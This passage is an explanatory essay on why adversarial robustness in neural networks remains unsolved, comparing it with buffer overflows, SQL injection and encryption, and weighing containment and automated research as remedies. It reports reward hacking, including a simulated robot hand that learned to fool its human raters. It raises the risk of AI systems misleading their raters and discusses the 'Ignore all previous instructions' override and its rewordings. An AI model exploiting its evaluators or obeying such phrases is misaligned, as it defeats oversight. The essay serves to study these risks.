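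On this view, the repair has been slow because the problem has been harmless, so the delay is little guide to how quickly people would fix a dangerous one. If a large part of the economy came to depend on vulnerable AI, the essay suggests, spending on robustness could rival all current spending on information security, or even a national defense budget, either of which is many times what is spent on robustness now.

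More money would probably help, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would have produced a quick repair. First, the number of papers grew more than tenfold after 2019 while the rate of improvement fell, so this kind of effort was bringing diminishing returns. Second, spending more on current methods would run into a physical limit, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that scaling up to human accuracy would take about a billion times the computation of their record network. The money would have to fund the search for a new idea, and nobody knows how much it would cost to find one.

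The objection also weakens the reassuring argument it was meant to protect. Early notice is valuable because it gives people time to fix a flaw before it does serious harm. If they make a serious effort only once the harm is large, they waste most of that time. Apart from what academic research achieves in the meantime, a flaw noticed ten years early is then about as likely to be fixed as one noticed a year early.

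A system can also be dangerous when no one is attacking it. Carlini argued that attackers are useful because they reveal the worst a system can do. If someone deliberately trying to cause a failure can't, chance is very unlikely to cause it either. If attacks would succeed easily, there is no such reassurance, even if no one has yet shown an interest in attacking the system.

In some systems, training exploits a network's errors as an attacker would, though nobody intends an attack. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a network that has learned from human ratings to score answers. Training adjusts the chatbot's weights to raise its scores, just as an attacker adjusts an image to raise the score of the wrong class. According to FAR.AI's essay, reward models give high scores to some strings of gibberish, so developers have to add a penalty that keeps the chatbot's writing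 close to normal text.

This need not end badly, because people can keep rating the chatbot's new answers and retrain the reward model on its mistakes. A less robust reward model needs more corrections, which cost money, but this approach may still work, and companies that sell chatbots have a strong reason to pay. According to the essay, such corrections help as long as people recognize the errors in time. The essay's concern is systems that find new errors faster than people can correct them, or that learn to mislead the people who rate them. Researchers have already seen a simulated robot hand learn to appear to grasp an object without doing so, because the human judges could not tell the difference.

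### Whether the target was too strict

Another objection is that researchers set themselves a harder task than necessary. Carlini said in his talk that the problem "might, in some sense, have been too hard," which is more tentative than later accounts suggest. In the task they chose, the attacker knows the entire model and may change any pixel, and the defender must classify every altered image correctly. A bank that reads checks, by contrast, can keep its model secret and limit how many pictures a customer submits.

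FAR.AI's essay uses a much easier standard for safety, under which robustness is solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A system could still lose 10% more than it should in a trade with a clever opponent, or even temporarily lose control of most of its resources, as long as the damage was not permanent and attackers eventually ran out of ways to exploit it. Raising CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74% to 90% is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that standard.

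The usual target is also partly unreasonable, because some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined look like another class to people. Carlini's claim to his audience that any five-year-old could solve the problem is true of a clear photograph of a cat, but not of all these images.

In other ways the target is too easy, because real attackers can do much more than make small changes to color values. The essay cites a 2018 list by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that includes rotating a picture, adding a conspicuous patch, and searching through real photographs for one that the classifier gets wrong. A network with perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could still be vulnerable to all of these, and defending against one kind of change can make a classifier weaker against another.

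The problem also remains unsolved when the attacker is not assumed to know everything about the system, as the 2026 attacks on commercial chatbots showed. Secrecy gave some protection, as expected against a less informed attacker, but did not come close to solving the problem.

The objection is most convincing as advice about which problems to choose. A lab that needs a model never to take one clearly defined action may succeed where designers of robust classifiers have failed. The objection does less to explain why the existing problem has taken so long, because researchers also failed at much easier versions of it. Many published defenses failed against attacks that stayed within the limits their inventors had chosen.

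### Safeguards around an unrepaired model

People use many machines that have known flaws. An unreliable component does little damage if other parts of the system catch its errors, so it may be enough to contain the flaw in time without removing it.

Researchers at FAR.AI favor this approach, which they call fault-tolerant alignment. They consider it more neglected than robustness research, and perhaps easier. They compare it to the computer security practice of giving each program only the permissions it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one program can't control the whole computer. An AI system would likewise have no access to the other systems that check it, so it could not practice deceiving them. Developers would also use several kinds of checks. One might test the system's behavior with difficult inputs while another examined its internal computations, and a warning from either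 would be enough to signal a problem.

The history of image classifiers gives some support to this idea. Eykholt and colleagues stopped most attacks on a vulnerable CIFAR-10 network by watching for series of similar queries. Altered pictures are easy to make, but they have rarely caused the serious harm that researchers once imagined. This suggests that other parts of the systems, or a lack of interested attackers, have prevented much of that harm.

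Safeguards built from neural networks can share the flaw they are meant to contain, as the detector networks of 2017 did. Safeguards therefore have to work in different ways, and at least one has to be reliable on its own. Limiting permissions makes that easier, because a small, simple component is easier to secure than a large one.

Containment also becomes harder as people give AI systems more to do. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, who may notice. A system that spends money or changes files on the user's behalf needs permission to do so, and an attacker can exploit each permission. Containment therefore works well for systems with narrow duties, but less well for the powerful systems that the argument about early notice is meant to cover.

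### Older flaws in ordinary software

Adversarial examples may also be an unrepresentative case, because anyone looking for a slow repair will choose a problem that remains unsolved, and people forget flaws that were fixed within a month. A fair estimate of how often early notice leads to timely repair would need a list of problems compiled before anyone knew the outcome. The four research problems that Hendrycks and colleagues listed in 2021 could serve as a start, but they are so broad that it would be hard to agree on when one had been solved.

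Williams-King and colleagues compare attacks on AI with memory corruption, a problem in ordinary software that has troubled programmers for decades. One example is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, such as a name. If the programmer forgot to check the input's length, an attacker can enter a longer text that overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. A skilled attacker can use this to take control of the computer.

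Programmers added one protection after another, and attackers found ways around each of them. The lasting solution was to switch to languages such as Rust, Go and Python, which do not let a program write outside the memory it has been given. The only other reliable method is to prove mathematically that the code is correct. Yet memory errors still make up about 70% of all reported vulnerabilities, according to Williams-King and colleagues, because so much software still uses the older languages C and C++.

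SQL injection is a simpler case. Many websites build a database command by inserting text that a visitor has typed, and a malicious visitor can type something that the database will treat as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but the flaw remains wherever they haven't done so.

Encryption has the most encouraging history, because it shows that a long series of broken defenses can end in one that lasts. FAR.AI's essay points out that for decades codebreakers kept up with the designers of ciphers. In the Second World War, both sides broke many of each other's codes. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, AES, has withstood constant scrutiny since 2001.

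| Flaw | Known remedy | Why the flaw persists |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Memory-safe languages, or proof that the code is correct | Much software still uses unsafe languages |
| SQL injection | Sending commands and text separately | Some programmers don't do it |
| Weak encryption | A modern cipher such as AES | Mostly repaired; old systems remain |
| Adversarial examples | None that preserves accuracy against realistic changes | No full remedy to adopt |

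The comparison shows that slow repair is common, so adversarial examples are less of an exception than the objection implies. It also shows that repair can be delayed both in finding a remedy and in putting it into use. For buffer overflows and SQL injection, most of the remaining delay is in putting remedies into use. For adversarial examples, researchers are still looking for a remedy, and adoption could be slow too. In 2022 the leading certified defense on ImageNet, DensePure, had 84% accuracy on unaltered images, which ordinary networks had reached four years earlier. A company that adopted it would have given up four years of progress in accuracy for protection against very small changes to an image.

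Certified defenses are the closest equivalent to a memory-safe language, since they rule out a whole class of attacks instead of blocking attacks one at a time. But a certificate covers only one picture and a small distance around it, while a memory-safe language covers every program written in it. Ordinary software can also be made nearly perfect, though doing so is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program on which the agency spent about $30 million a year. It had about four errors, or 0.01 per thousand lines, whereas typical professional code of that length would have between 6,000 and 20,000. NASA could do this because engineers can write down what each line is supposed to do, whereas nobody can write down what makes a picture a cat.

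Language models have already had one fast but limited repair. Beginning in September 2022, users could get OpenAI's leading models to disregard a developer's instructions by typing "Ignore all previous instructions." The trick worked for 22 months, until OpenAI announced a method that teaches a model to give some instructions priority over others. The method blocked that sentence, but Williams-King and colleagues found that attackers were still exploiting the same underlying confusion with different wording. A model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one continuous string, without the kind of firm boundary that solved SQL injection.

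### Automating the research

The most hopeful objection is that AI systems may do much of the research in future, so a repair that would have taken people twenty years might take two. FAR.AI's essay considers systems that automate research one of the more likely routes to very powerful AI. It suggests that such AI might lead to a solution, because research would become cheaper and companies would have more financial reason to fund it.

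AI could speed up testing sooner than any other part of the repair. Bad tests delayed the field for years, because designers and reviewers believed in defenses that an expert could break in an afternoon. The best language models of mid-2025 already broke 37% of the real defenses in AutoAdvExBench, for a few dollars each. A conference that ran such a tool on every submission would catch many false claims before publication. Designers could also learn within hours that an idea had failed, instead of waiting two years for someone to attack it properly.

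Faster testing would not produce a good defense by itself. A program that revises a defense until an automated attack fails could repeat the mistake human researchers have made, but much faster. It could succeed by making the classifier robust or by finding a weakness in the attack, and the second has always been easier. Defensive distillation, thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all all passed their inventors' tests because of weaknesses in the attacks used. People would still have to make sure that the attack improved at least as fast as the defense, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed attack can keep up.

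Attackers could automate their work too, so the essay does not assume that faster research would favor defense. It argues that defense might gain an advantage if there is a solution that is hard to find but very hard to break once found, as AES turned out to be. Defenders would then eventually find it, and attackers would gain little from their own extra research. If no such solution exists for image recognition or language, faster research on both sides could leave the balance where it is. Theoretical work has not settled whether one exists. Human vision shows that a system can do much better than current networks, though it may have weaknesses that nobody has been able to search for in the same way.

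Another difficulty is that an AI system able to solve robustness would be powerful but still vulnerable until it had done so. FAR.AI's essay compares this period to a childhood during which people must protect the system. Developers could guard against outside attackers by keeping the system off the internet and limiting who can use it. Those measures would not protect the reward models and other networks used to train and check the system, because these have to interact with it. If the system learned to exploit their errors, its training could go wrong, and developers could receive a proposed solution to adversarial examples from a badly trained system. They would need to check the solution without relying on the same vulnerable networks, for example with a mathematical proof or an attack designed by people.
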